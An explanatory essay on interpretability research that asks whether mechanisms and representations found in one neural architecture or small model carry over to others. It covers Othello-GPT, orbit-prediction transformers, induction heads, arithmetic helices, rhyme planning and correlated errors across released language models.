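Some differences between architectures don't disappear with more data. The clearest example is copying the input. A state-space model has to carry everything it will need in a summary of fixed size. A token chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits to record, so a summary of one million bits can hold at most about 64,000 such tokens, however much data the model is trained on. A transformer can look back at the original tokens, so its memory grows with the input.

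The same limit applies to recall, such as finding one person's number in a long telephone directory. A state-space model processes the directory before the question specifies which number to find, so it must store all of them or risk losing the right one. A transformer can search the directory after the question is given.

The counting argument sets only an upper limit and doesn't show how well either design learns to copy. Transformers also have trouble copying sequences that contain repeated items and are longer than those they trained on. But the argument does show that two networks can use the same algorithm, as Pythia and Mamba apparently do for induction, and still differ greatly in how much material the algorithm can handle.

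Average losses could easily hide such a difference, because predicting most words in ordinary text doesn't require copying something exactly from thousands of words earlier. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results may show a small effect of this difference. In all four comparisons where the models had trained on FineWeb-Edu or C4, Llama's loss on The Pile was 0.08 to 0.17 lower than Mamba's. The Pile includes computer code, in which the same names recur exactly, so better copying is one possible explanation, but the team didn't test it.

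Convolutional networks and transformers also differ in how they can process an image. A convolutional layer with filters three pixels wide combines only neighbouring pixels. After five such layers, if the network doesn't shrink the image, each position draws on an area 11 pixels wide. A vision transformer can combine opposite corners of the image in its first layer, so it can have a circuit there that compares distant parts of the image, which such a convolutional network can't. The early layers of the two designs may therefore compute quite different things even if their later layers end up with similar dimensions.

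### When the architecture is the right thing to match

When very different architectures learn the same thing from the same data, the main reason to expect a new system to learn it too is that the system shares their data or objective. Knowing that it also shares an architecture with one of them should raise the probability only slightly. For example, a feature that both Pythia and Mamba learned from The Pile gives hardly any reason to expect a similar feature in a transformer trained on protein sequences.

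A shared architecture is much better evidence that another system can learn an ability when only one design learns it, as in Chan and colleagues' comparison of transformers with older recurrent networks, or when the ability depends on something the other designs lack. If a transformer can find one line in a very long document, another transformer is more likely to do the same than a state-space model trained on identical text. So before relying on a shared architecture, it's worth checking whether a different design has succeeded on the same data. Few researchers have done this with the largest language models, because it requires training a second model at similar expense.

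## What did a network trained on Othello moves show about language models?

A small transformer trained on Othello moves is the standard example in the debate over whether language models represent the world that their text describes. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. For example, if White has discs on C4 and D4 and Black has one on E4, Black can play B4 and turn both white discs black. Because a move changes squares other than the one played, working out the board from a list of moves requires computing which discs each move flips.

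Some researchers had argued that a network trained only to predict the next word could learn correlations but not the process behind the text. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Emergent World Representations* using a process they fully understood, the game of Othello. Their network, Othello-GPT, was a GPT-style transformer with eight layers. It took a list of squares as input, with a separate token for each of the 60 squares where players can move, and was trained to predict the next move. It started from random weights and was given no rules, no picture of the board and no information about which squares are adjacent.

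The researchers trained one copy of the network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the first copy's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second copy's was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

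### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activity, were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares. Probes with an extra layer were wrong on only 1.7% when reading from the network's best layer. A probe that powerful might have worked out the board from the moves by itself, but the same kind of probe was wrong on 26.2% of squares when the researchers applied it to an untrained network. The trained network must therefore have done most of the computation needed to get from the moves to the board.

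To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers changed it. For example, they could adjust the network's activity until the probe's output for E6 changed from a white disc to a black one. They repeated the adjustment in several successive layers, because later layers also use information about earlier moves and partly undid a change made in only one layer. If the network used its representation of the board to predict moves, the moves it predicted should now be legal on the altered board.

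The researchers tested this intervention in 2,000 positions. If the altered board allowed eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors on boards that legal play can reach and 0.06 on boards that it can't. Without the intervention, its predictions averaged about 2.6 errors when judged against the altered boards. This is strong evidence that the network used a representation of the board, especially because the unreachable boards can't have occurred in its training games.

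The network trained on championship games had the same architecture as the one trained on random games, but the best probe had a higher error rate when reading the board from it, at 9.4%. This may be because its training set was about 180 times smaller. The random-game network's predicted moves depended mostly on the discs that made them legal, while the championship network's also depended on many other discs, probably because experts choose moves for strategic reasons.

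### "Mine" and "yours"

Because linear probes had failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was nonlinear "in an essential way". Nanda and co-authors showed in 2023 that the probes had failed because of their labels. They trained linear probes to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that this reduced the error rate to less than 10%.

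An example shows why the labels matter. Suppose the network records a square as +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. A black disc then gives +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A linear probe can't identify black discs from this number, because its sign flips each turn, but a nonlinear probe can by combining the number with information about whose turn it is.

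The new labels also made interventions much simpler. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) explain in *MetaOthello* that researchers could now change a disc on the network's internal board by adding a fixed list of numbers to the network's activity. The coding suits the task because the network predicts moves for both players, and the same rules apply to each. Any architecture trained on these games might benefit from this coding, so it isn't clearly a product of the transformer design.

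### From Othello to language

Othello-GPT is a transformer trained only to predict the next item in a sequence, and it came to represent the hidden state that its sequences depended on. Most language models are transformers with the same kind of objective, and text depends on the state of the world. The inference, roughly, is that language models probably represent the world too.

Li and colleagues were more cautious, hoping that their methods would be useful for natural language and suggesting that researchers first study language models whose training text included game records. Yuan and Søgaard went further and presented their Othello results as a counter-example to the claim that a system trained on a single kind of data can't connect symbols to what they stand for. Chawla and colleagues suggested that the repeated discovery of such representations reflects a general property of "sequence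 models", a wider class than transformers.

Othello-GPT shows that training a network to predict the next item can produce a world model. It is much weaker evidence that a particular language model has a world model of, say, a kitchen or an economy, because the two cases differ in several important ways.

The moves of an Othello game determine the board completely, whereas a text leaves out most facts about the situation it describes. "She put the keys in the drawer" doesn't specify which drawer, or what else is in it. Othello is also limited to 64 squares, and nearly every prediction depends on the board. A language model can predict most words without keeping track of any particular object, so training does much less to encourage this.

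The data were also unusually clean. Every random game followed the rules, while ordinary text contains errors, lies and fiction. The 20 million training games contain about 1.2 billion moves, all in Othello. Othello-GPT has roughly 25 million weights, judging by its depth and width, and could use all of them for Othello. A large language model has far more weights but must use them for a vast range of subjects, so its size doesn't guarantee a better model of any one of them.

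Direct evidence from language models avoids these problems. For example, Chawla and colleagues cite work by Gurnee and Tegmark on how language models represent space and time. More evidence of this kind reduces the need to rely on the analogy with Othello.

### The same game in other architectures

Yuan and Søgaard trained seven models on Li and colleagues' games. GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 are decoder-only transformers, in which a single stack of layers reads the sequence and predicts what comes next. Bart, T5 and Flan-T5 are encoder-decoder transformers, in which one stack reads the input and another produces the output. The table shows how often each model's top prediction was an illegal move after training on different numbers of random games, with no earlier training on language.

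| Model | 2,000 games | 20,000 games | 2 million games | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49.2% | 26.8% | 10.4% | under 0.1% |
| LLaMA-2 | 57.1% | 35.4% | 10.2% | under 0.1% |
| Mistral | 48.2% | 34.4% | 8.3% | under 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 45.9% | 37.8% | 9.2% | under 0.1% |
| Bart | 73.6% | 31.7% | 16.3% | under 0.1% |
| T5 | 65.8% | 28.7% | 10.1% | under 0.1% |
| Flan-T5 | 35.6% | 23.7% | 7.7% | under 0.1% |

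Neither type of model was clearly better, and the amount of training data affected the results far more than the design did. The models did worse when they had to produce two moves in a row, with error rates of 2.8% to 5.5% even after training on all the games.

The team also looked for a linear map from one model's internal activity to another's and measured how well the results matched. GPT-2 and Bart, which are different types of model, reached a similarity of 93.1% on random games when the team fitted the map to paired examples. LLaMA-2 and Mistral, both decoder-only, reached only 74.2%. In this small set of comparisons, the models with more similar designs did not have more similar representations.

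These results support the claim that training on Othello moves leads networks to represent the board, since the finding doesn't depend on one model or on probes alone. They also suggest that the architecture matters less than the games and training objective the networks shared, which are the more likely explanation. The features that Pythia and Mamba both learned from The Pile suggest the same.

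The similarity scores warrant some caution, though, because they come from models trained on only 20,000 games. The models compared still predicted illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time on random games, so models can evidently agree closely without having learned the rules well.

The seven language models in the study learned the game from Othello moves, so the study doesn't show that the existing versions of those models contain an Othello board. Versions that started from weights already trained on language often did worse. After 200,000 random games, LLaMA-2's error rate was 33.4% with language pretraining and 16.9% without.

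All seven models are transformers, so they can't show what other designs would do. But a network doesn't need to be a transformer to learn to play Othello legally. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained an RNN, an LSTM, a transformer, Mamba and Mamba-2 on the game. The top prediction was a legal move 99.2% of the time for the RNN, 99.6% for the LSTM and 99.9% for each of the other three.

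### Several sets of rules in one network

Text describes many processes with different rules, whereas ordinary Othello games all follow one set. Chawla and colleagues studied a simple version of this mixture of rules. They trained small transformers, the same size as Othello-GPT, on equal mixtures of two games drawn from ordinary Othello and three variants. In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs, so a move that traps four leaves the middle two alone. In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move next to any disc of their own colour. Iago has the same rules as Othello but scrambles the tokens that stand for the squares.

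The networks played both games in each mixture almost perfectly, and they mostly used one representation of the board for both. Probes trained on ordinary Othello could change that representation in NoMidFlip or DelFlank nearly as effectively as probes trained on those games. For Othello and Iago, a single rotation raised the similarity between the directions that encoded the squares from 0.03 to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated in the same way.

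A sequence of moves can often stay legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip for a long time, even though it produces different boards. Chawla and colleagues traced the network's choice between the two sets of rules to a small circuit in its fourth and fifth layers. They then changed that circuit in games that still fit both sets of rules. Before the change, moves legal only in ordinary Othello had 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in just one of the two games. Changing the circuit could raise that share to 68% or lower it to 1%.

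The network handled DelFlank differently. Out of 20 million DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be compatible with ordinary Othello after ten moves. In those cases, probes read the Othello board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only about 67%. The network seems to represent the board accurately for the likelier game, Othello, while its representation of the DelFlank board deteriorates.

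This makes the analogy with language somewhat stronger, because it shows that one transformer can handle conflicting rules without building a separate model for each. But it also suggests that a network may represent a situation poorly when that situation rarely affects its predictions, and many situations described in text must rarely do so. The experiments tested only one architecture on equal mixtures of two games, so they don't show what happens with thousands of overlapping processes.

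### One board or many local rules?

A network can represent the board without having learned a simple procedure for updating it. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by a group writing as jylin04, which found that an Othello network's computations amounted to a "bag of heuristics" instead of a coherent world model. One such heuristic might be "A4 is legal if it is empty, B4 is theirs and C4 is mine". That rule covers only one short line on the board, so a network would need a great many like it.

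Li and colleagues' results are compatible with the network relying on many local rules, which can together produce an accurate board. The interventions altered the finished board, not the steps that led to it, so they provide little evidence about how the network tracks a long series of flips. If it does rely on local rules, it may fail in unusual games where the right rule is missing.

Vafa and colleagues also asked whether a trained network relies on the board when it learns something new. They assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each board and fine-tuned the network on 100 examples. Then they checked whether it gave the same answer for different sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and whether it distinguished different boards. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and scored each property from 0 (no better than an uninformative model) to 1 (perfect).

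The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, almost the same as an untrained transformer (0.71). It did worse than the untrained one at distinguishing different boards (0.62 versus 0.84), and was particularly likely to confuse boards that allow the same legal moves. Similarly, networks fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often produced boards that were wrong in places but still allowed the right set of legal moves. This makes sense because the training objective rewards only the information needed to predict the next move.

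Training on moves helped with other tasks that depend on the board. When the networks had to judge whether black or white had more discs, the transformer's accuracy was 95.6%, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that started from random weights. Mamba-2 reached 97.0%, but the RNN only 79.2%. All five architectures had learned to play legally, so their similar success on the original task did not reliably predict how well they would do on a new one.

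### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

The same paper contains a stronger counterexample to the idea that a network that predicts well has a world model. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, about 20 billion tokens, to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. On solar systems it hadn't been trained on, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times lower than that of a rule that assumes each planet stays where it is.

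Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict this force, then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all of them wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when the researchers applied it to a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

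A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass if its sun is much heavier, so no network could work out the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. The masses don't change within a system, so the network only had to learn how the force varies with distance, but it still failed. The five formulas don't necessarily mean that the network had five laws, because symbolic regression returns some formula even for inaccurate predictions that follow no law.

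The team also gave a smaller test to three general language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the positions in five solar systems and ten force values per system, but the prompt didn't say that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and none of the resulting formulas was Newton's. All three models were surely trained on text about gravity, so they may have known Newton's law even though they didn't apply it to the unlabelled numbers.

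### The reply from Liu and colleagues

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the failure came from particular choices in the network's design and training. They kept the transformer but changed how it received positions, added noise during training and shortened the history it could use.

Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The tokens' representations started out random, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. The best linear estimate of a coordinate from these representations had an R² of about 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. A network that places the planets inaccurately can't accurately calculate their distances or the forces that depend on them.

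In a simpler test with points moving back and forth along a line, the remaining error followed this formula:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Here V is the number of intervals and D is the number of training tokens. Halving the number of intervals cuts the error by about 60%, and doubling the data cuts it by about 55%. This may help explain why Othello networks could learn the layout of their board, because their tokens also start out unrelated but there are only 60 of them. Yuan and Søgaard found that in their two best models, the token most similar to a predicted square was the one for an adjacent square.

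Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But small errors then grew as the network fed its predictions back in, and the predicted planet could fall into the sun. They corrected this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, the network predicted better with continuous coordinates than with tokens at every amount of training data they tried.

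Even then, the network did not represent forces precisely until the researchers reduced its context length, the number of past positions it could use, to two. The reason is in the mathematics of motion. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. Suppose a planet's coordinate goes from 10 to 9. At constant speed it would next be 8, so if it is actually 7.5, the acceleration accounts for the remaining −0.5. A network with only two positions has to work out that correction from where the planet is. A network with 100 positions has another option: it can fit an ellipse to the path, as Kepler did, and continue the curve.

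The probes matched this account:

| Context length | R² for reading the force | R² for reading the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with the longer context predicted future positions more accurately, so a developer who chose between the two by prediction accuracy would choose the one that represents the force less precisely.

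The reply explains much of the original failure, but not all of it. Liu and colleagues used simpler data, in which a single planet orbits a fixed sun of constant mass and the time step is always the same. Their evidence about forces comes from linear probes, not interventions, and they did not repeat the fine-tuning test that the first network failed. The high score for force at a context length of two is also less surprising than it looks, because an accurate prediction from two positions almost has to contain the acceleration.

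### How exact does "same architecture" have to be?

The networks with context lengths of 2 and 100 have what most people would call the same architecture. Both are transformers trained on the same kind of orbits with the same objective. Yet context length largely determined whether forces or ellipses were easiest to read from their activity. A claim that two networks work in the same way therefore needs a much closer match than both being transformers. They should at least match in how they receive input, how much earlier input they can use and whether their training included noise.

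A claim about performance may not require the systems to match as closely. Networks with either context length could predict orbits, and all five of Vafa's architectures learned to make legal Othello moves.

Othello-GPT and a large language model differ far more than Liu's two networks do. Even their inputs differ. Each of Othello-GPT's tokens stands for one square, while a language model's tokens are pieces of words that don't correspond to the parts of any one system. Othello-GPT gives researchers a good reason to look for world models in language models, but they have to test a particular model to find out whether it has a world model and what that world model represents.

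## Do mechanisms found in small models appear in large ones?

Researchers can examine every part of a two-layer network but not of a large language model, so they often treat a mechanism found in a small or specialised network as a prediction about large ones. Three of these predictions can be compared with later evidence: that language models continue repeated text with induction heads, add numbers using periodic functions, and represent future outputs and use them to choose the present one.

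### Induction heads

An induction head is the later of two attention heads that together let a transformer complete a repeated phrase such as "Harlow Street". It relies on information that the other head stores in an earlier layer.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains that this mechanism appears in transformers with two layers but not in those with one, which have no earlier layer to leave the record. The mechanism follows a rule instead of a list of common phrases, so it also works on sequences that make no sense. The researchers, at Anthropic, which develops Claude, used such sequences to define induction heads. They gave a network a random sequence of tokens twice and called a head an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had come next the first time and made the network more likely to predict it.

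The main hypothesis of "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" was that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. The paper defined in-context learning as any improvement in prediction as a text goes on, and measured it by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. For the hypothesis to be true, the heads would have to match similar words as well as identical ones, so that they could continue patterns of meaning as well as exact repetitions.

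The team studied 34 transformers during training and ran more than 50,000 tests in which they disabled attention heads. Models with more than one layer formed induction heads during a short period early in training, when most of their in-context learning also appeared. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement in in-context learning shifted to the same time. Disabling the induction heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning.

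For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational. Olsson and colleagues argued that many measurements changed smoothly from small models to large ones, so the simplest explanation was that both used the same mechanism. They called their case circumstantial, and it closely resembles the argument from a shared architecture.

Later work provided causal evidence in larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights on artificial sequences whose pattern they had to learn from the context. Disabling all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance. The largest model did much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little or no difference.

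So larger models do have induction heads and depend on them for some tasks, as predicted. It is less clear that the heads account for most in-context learning, because artificial sequences suit them especially well and the 3-billion-weight model evidently had another way to make predictions, unless the researchers missed some of its induction heads.

There is also a partial theory of why training produces these heads. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a modified two-layer transformer on a minimal task. They proved that its weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace during training, and found in experiments that only three of those dimensions account for the appearance of an induction head. The time the head takes to appear grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples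 that time.

Wang and colleagues found that Mamba, which has no attention heads, also learned to complete repeated patterns, so the transformer design can't fully explain this ability. Ordinary text is full of repeated names and phrases, and any capable sequence model would probably predict it better by learning something similar.

### Adding numbers

The small networks that learned addition on a clock face represented numbers as points on circles. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so a language model might not need circles. It could place numbers along a line and add their distances from zero.

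Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both a line and circles in three transformers with 6 to 8 billion weights: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They used sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time respectively. The activity for a number a closely fitted a weighted combination of a itself and four pairs of waves:

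cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair gives a position on a circle, and that position repeats every T numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a helix because, as the number increases, its position moves around the circles and along the line.

To represent the sum 36 + 59, the circle with T = 10 uses 36 degrees for each unit, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The angles add up to 540, which is one full turn plus 180, and 180 degrees stands for a last digit of 5. On the circle with T = 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4, and their sum of 342 degrees stands for 95. The numbers 95 and 195 share a position on that circle but have different positions on the line.

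To test whether GPT-J used this helix representation, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced its activity at that number with the activity the helix formula gives for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the correct answer's score 86% as much as inserting GPT-J's real activity for the right number did. A polynomial formula reached only 37%. The helix formula did less well on some other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5, it reached 66%, compared with 85% for a general-purpose compression of the activity, so GPT-J may represent numbers in other ways too.

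In all three models, the activity at the end of the sum also fitted a helix for a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as compelling evidence that the models use the clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into the helix for the answer. The clock and pizza methods differ at that step. They mention that a network using the pizza method can also end up with waves that depend on a + b. They therefore have strong evidence that the models represent numbers using circles, but much weaker evidence that the models add them with the clock algorithm.

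In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already reached a different conclusion about two of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion weights, and concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each narrow down the answer. They also doubted that the algorithms found in small specialised networks extend to general language models.

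Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons while language models added, subtracted, multiplied and divided. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce most of the correct answers. One neuron responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range more likely. For 226 − 68, it raises the probability of 158 along with many wrong answers. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number, and the model outputs 158 because enough of them make it more likely.

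The researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons to a type of rule. When they disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. They also checked whether Pythia had relied on another method earlier in training. At every stage they tested, disabling 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match the problem, reduced accuracy almost to zero, so the rules were evidently important long before training ended.

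In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transformer that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model, replacing its neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They traced how the features affected one another, then checked the results by changing the original model's activity.

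Claude used two main paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the one, so a model's own explanation is poor evidence about its mechanism.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in very different texts. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959, which gives 1995 for volume 36. Replacing this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

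These accounts overlap considerably. A number's position on the circle with T = 2 shows whether it is even, and its position on the circle with T = 10 shows its last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark approximated the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons as sums of waves and a linear part, and GPT-J did about 75% as well with these approximations as with the real values. The small networks were therefore a good guide to the periodic representations, but not to the rough estimates of size, because clock arithmetic only needs the remainder.

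The mechanism also seems to depend on details that vary among transformers. The helix for the answer had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect this is because its MLPs, unlike those in the other two, multiply two sets of values together. Gemma-2-9B splits numbers into single digits before processing them, so it must need an additional method for combining digits.

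### Looking ahead

The first evidence that networks look ahead came from games. Lindsey and colleagues describe work by Jenner and co-authors on a chess-playing network that represents its own best future moves and uses them to choose its current move. They also mention studies of recurrent networks that learn to plan in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

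Planning clearly helps in these games. Language models mostly learn by predicting the next token, so a model could plausibly improvise each line of a rhyming poem and look for a rhyme only at the end. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find this in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead, with different wording earlier in the line. The same kind of change at any other position did not affect the last word. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time.

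The game-playing networks were a good guide to one general point, that a network can represent a later output and use it to shape the outputs before it, but they don't show that Claude uses the same mechanism. A planned rhyme is one word whose place in the line is already known, whereas a chess plan has to account for the opponent's replies, so quite different computations could both count as planning. A shared architecture also can't explain whatever Claude and the Sokoban networks have in common, because Claude is a transformer and those networks are recurrent.

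Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some of the features. They also cite research that found no evidence of planning in small language models but tentative signs that larger ones look ahead more. If that is right, anyone who had studied only small language models would have wrongly predicted that Claude doesn't plan. The absence of a mechanism in a small model is therefore weak evidence that a larger one lacks it.

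### Neurons that recur

A mechanism can reappear in another network without using the same parts. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) looked for matching neurons in five separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small. They recorded each neuron's activity over 5 million tokens and found the neuron in another copy whose activity correlated with it most. They counted a neuron as universal if this correlation was more than 0.5 higher than its best correlation with a randomly mixed version of the other copy's neurons.

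| Required margin over the random baseline | Universal after 100,000 steps | Universal after 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% |

Even between copies of the same small model, only about one neuron in eighteen had a close match by the main standard. Those neurons were fairly stable, and more than 80% of them still had a close match later in training.

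The universal neurons also seem to matter more than most neurons. Disabling them changed the model's predictions substantially, especially in the first layer, while the paper reports that disabling all the non-universal neurons had very little effect. If so, the model hardly needs 94% of the neurons in its MLPs. That would be very surprising, so this comparison in particular needs an independent check.

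The networks may still share many features, as two Pythia models did in Wang and colleagues' comparison. But a researcher who finds an interesting neuron in one model shouldn't expect a counterpart in another, even one of the same size and design.

Broad descriptions of what small models compute have carried over to large ones better than details of how they compute it. When a token recurs, larger language models can copy what followed it last time. They also represent numbers periodically and, at least sometimes, represent a word well before producing it. But it remains doubtful that they combine numbers by the clock algorithm, and there is no direct evidence that they plan the way a game-playing network does. One plausible reason is that the training data make certain computations useful to networks of any size but allow many ways to carry them out.

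### Finding what one looks for

Some of this success may come from how researchers search. One team looked for a helix in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B and found one. Another tried to match the neurons in the same two models to simple rules and found that most neurons fitted. Both explanations passed causal tests, which can show that an explanation captures something the network uses, but not that it is the only good explanation or the best one.

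Both teams were partly guided by what people already know about numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark included the circle with T = 100 partly because we count in base ten. To check that the formula wouldn't fit just anything, they also fitted a helix to the numbers in random order, and that helix had no causal effect. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are ones humans can recognise, and that a method without this bias would be better.

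The search for induction heads has the same problem. A researcher who tests every head on repeated random tokens will find the heads that copy, but will learn little about what else those heads do or about mechanisms the test doesn't cover. Olsson and colleagues observed that some induction heads also did more abstract kinds of in-context learning.

Lindsey and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with a method that assumes less about what the model does. Their finding about rhymes is more convincing because they expected the opposite. But the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as a biased sample. If simpler mechanisms are easier to trace, the examples will make the model look more orderly than it is.

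Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Claude because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights, but they can apply the same method to open models. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies it to a mechanism that researchers already understood. This is a sensible way to check the method, but it doesn't show whether other companies' models plan rhymes.

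Arithmetic is a better example of agreement between companies' models. Nikankin and colleagues found rules about ranges and remainders in open models from two developers, and Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic later found similar rules in Claude using a different method. Lindsey and colleagues list as open questions how universal the mechanisms behind their other findings are and how they change with scale.

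Barez and colleagues report growing calls for interpretability researchers to make claims that others can reproduce and could prove wrong. For a mechanism found in a small model, this would mean predicting exactly what should appear in a larger model before examining it, testing at least one rival explanation, and publishing the result even if the mechanism is missing.

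## How alike are released models that share a design?

Developers have released hundreds of language models, and many of them have answered the same test questions. Researchers can compare those answers, without training new models or looking inside existing ones, to see whether models that share a design also make the same mistakes. The largest such comparison found that models with the same design share mistakes somewhat more often than other models do. But these models usually have other things in common too, so it is hard to tell how much of the similarity comes from the design.

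### Agreement on wrong answers

Two good models give the same answer to most questions because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

Their largest dataset came from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They started with the 500 most accurate of its 2,041 models and dropped those without usable data. Of the rest, they kept all the models from major developers and up to five from each person who had modified someone else's model. This left 349 models, which form 60,726 pairs. Each model had answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions.

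If two models each pick a wrong answer at random on a question with k options, they will match with probability 1/(k − 1). This chance rate is about 11% for questions with ten options, which most had, and averages 12.7% over all the questions. The models matched 42.3% of the time on average, and every pair matched more often than chance. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, the average was 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

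However, even unrelated models can agree more often than random guessing would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has nine wrong options, and models that err choose one of them 60% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Two unrelated models that both err would then choose the same option 38% of the time (0.6² + 8 × 0.05² = 0.38). Much of the agreement may therefore come from the questions.

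Some of this agreement comes from faulty questions. An earlier study of 37 models, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), found seven questions on which at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such cases exceptional, but they show that models can agree on an answer marked wrong because it is actually correct.

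### What a shared architecture adds

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how agreement varies with each property of a pair when the others stay the same. A pair of average models with different architectures and developers gave the same answer to 39.8% of the questions both got wrong. The table shows how this figure changes, and its last two rows combine three of the regression's coefficients.

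| Property of the pair | Change in agreement, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Same architecture | +7.6 |
| Same developer | +6.6 |
| Difference in size larger by one standard deviation | −2.2 |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 |
| Both models two standard deviations more accurate than average | +14.5 |

Out of 100 questions that two models both get wrong, models with different architectures and developers would give the same wrong answer to about 40, compared with about 13 if they guessed randomly. Pairs that share an architecture but not a developer would match on about 47, and pairs that share both would match on about 54, so most of the agreement occurs even without a shared architecture.

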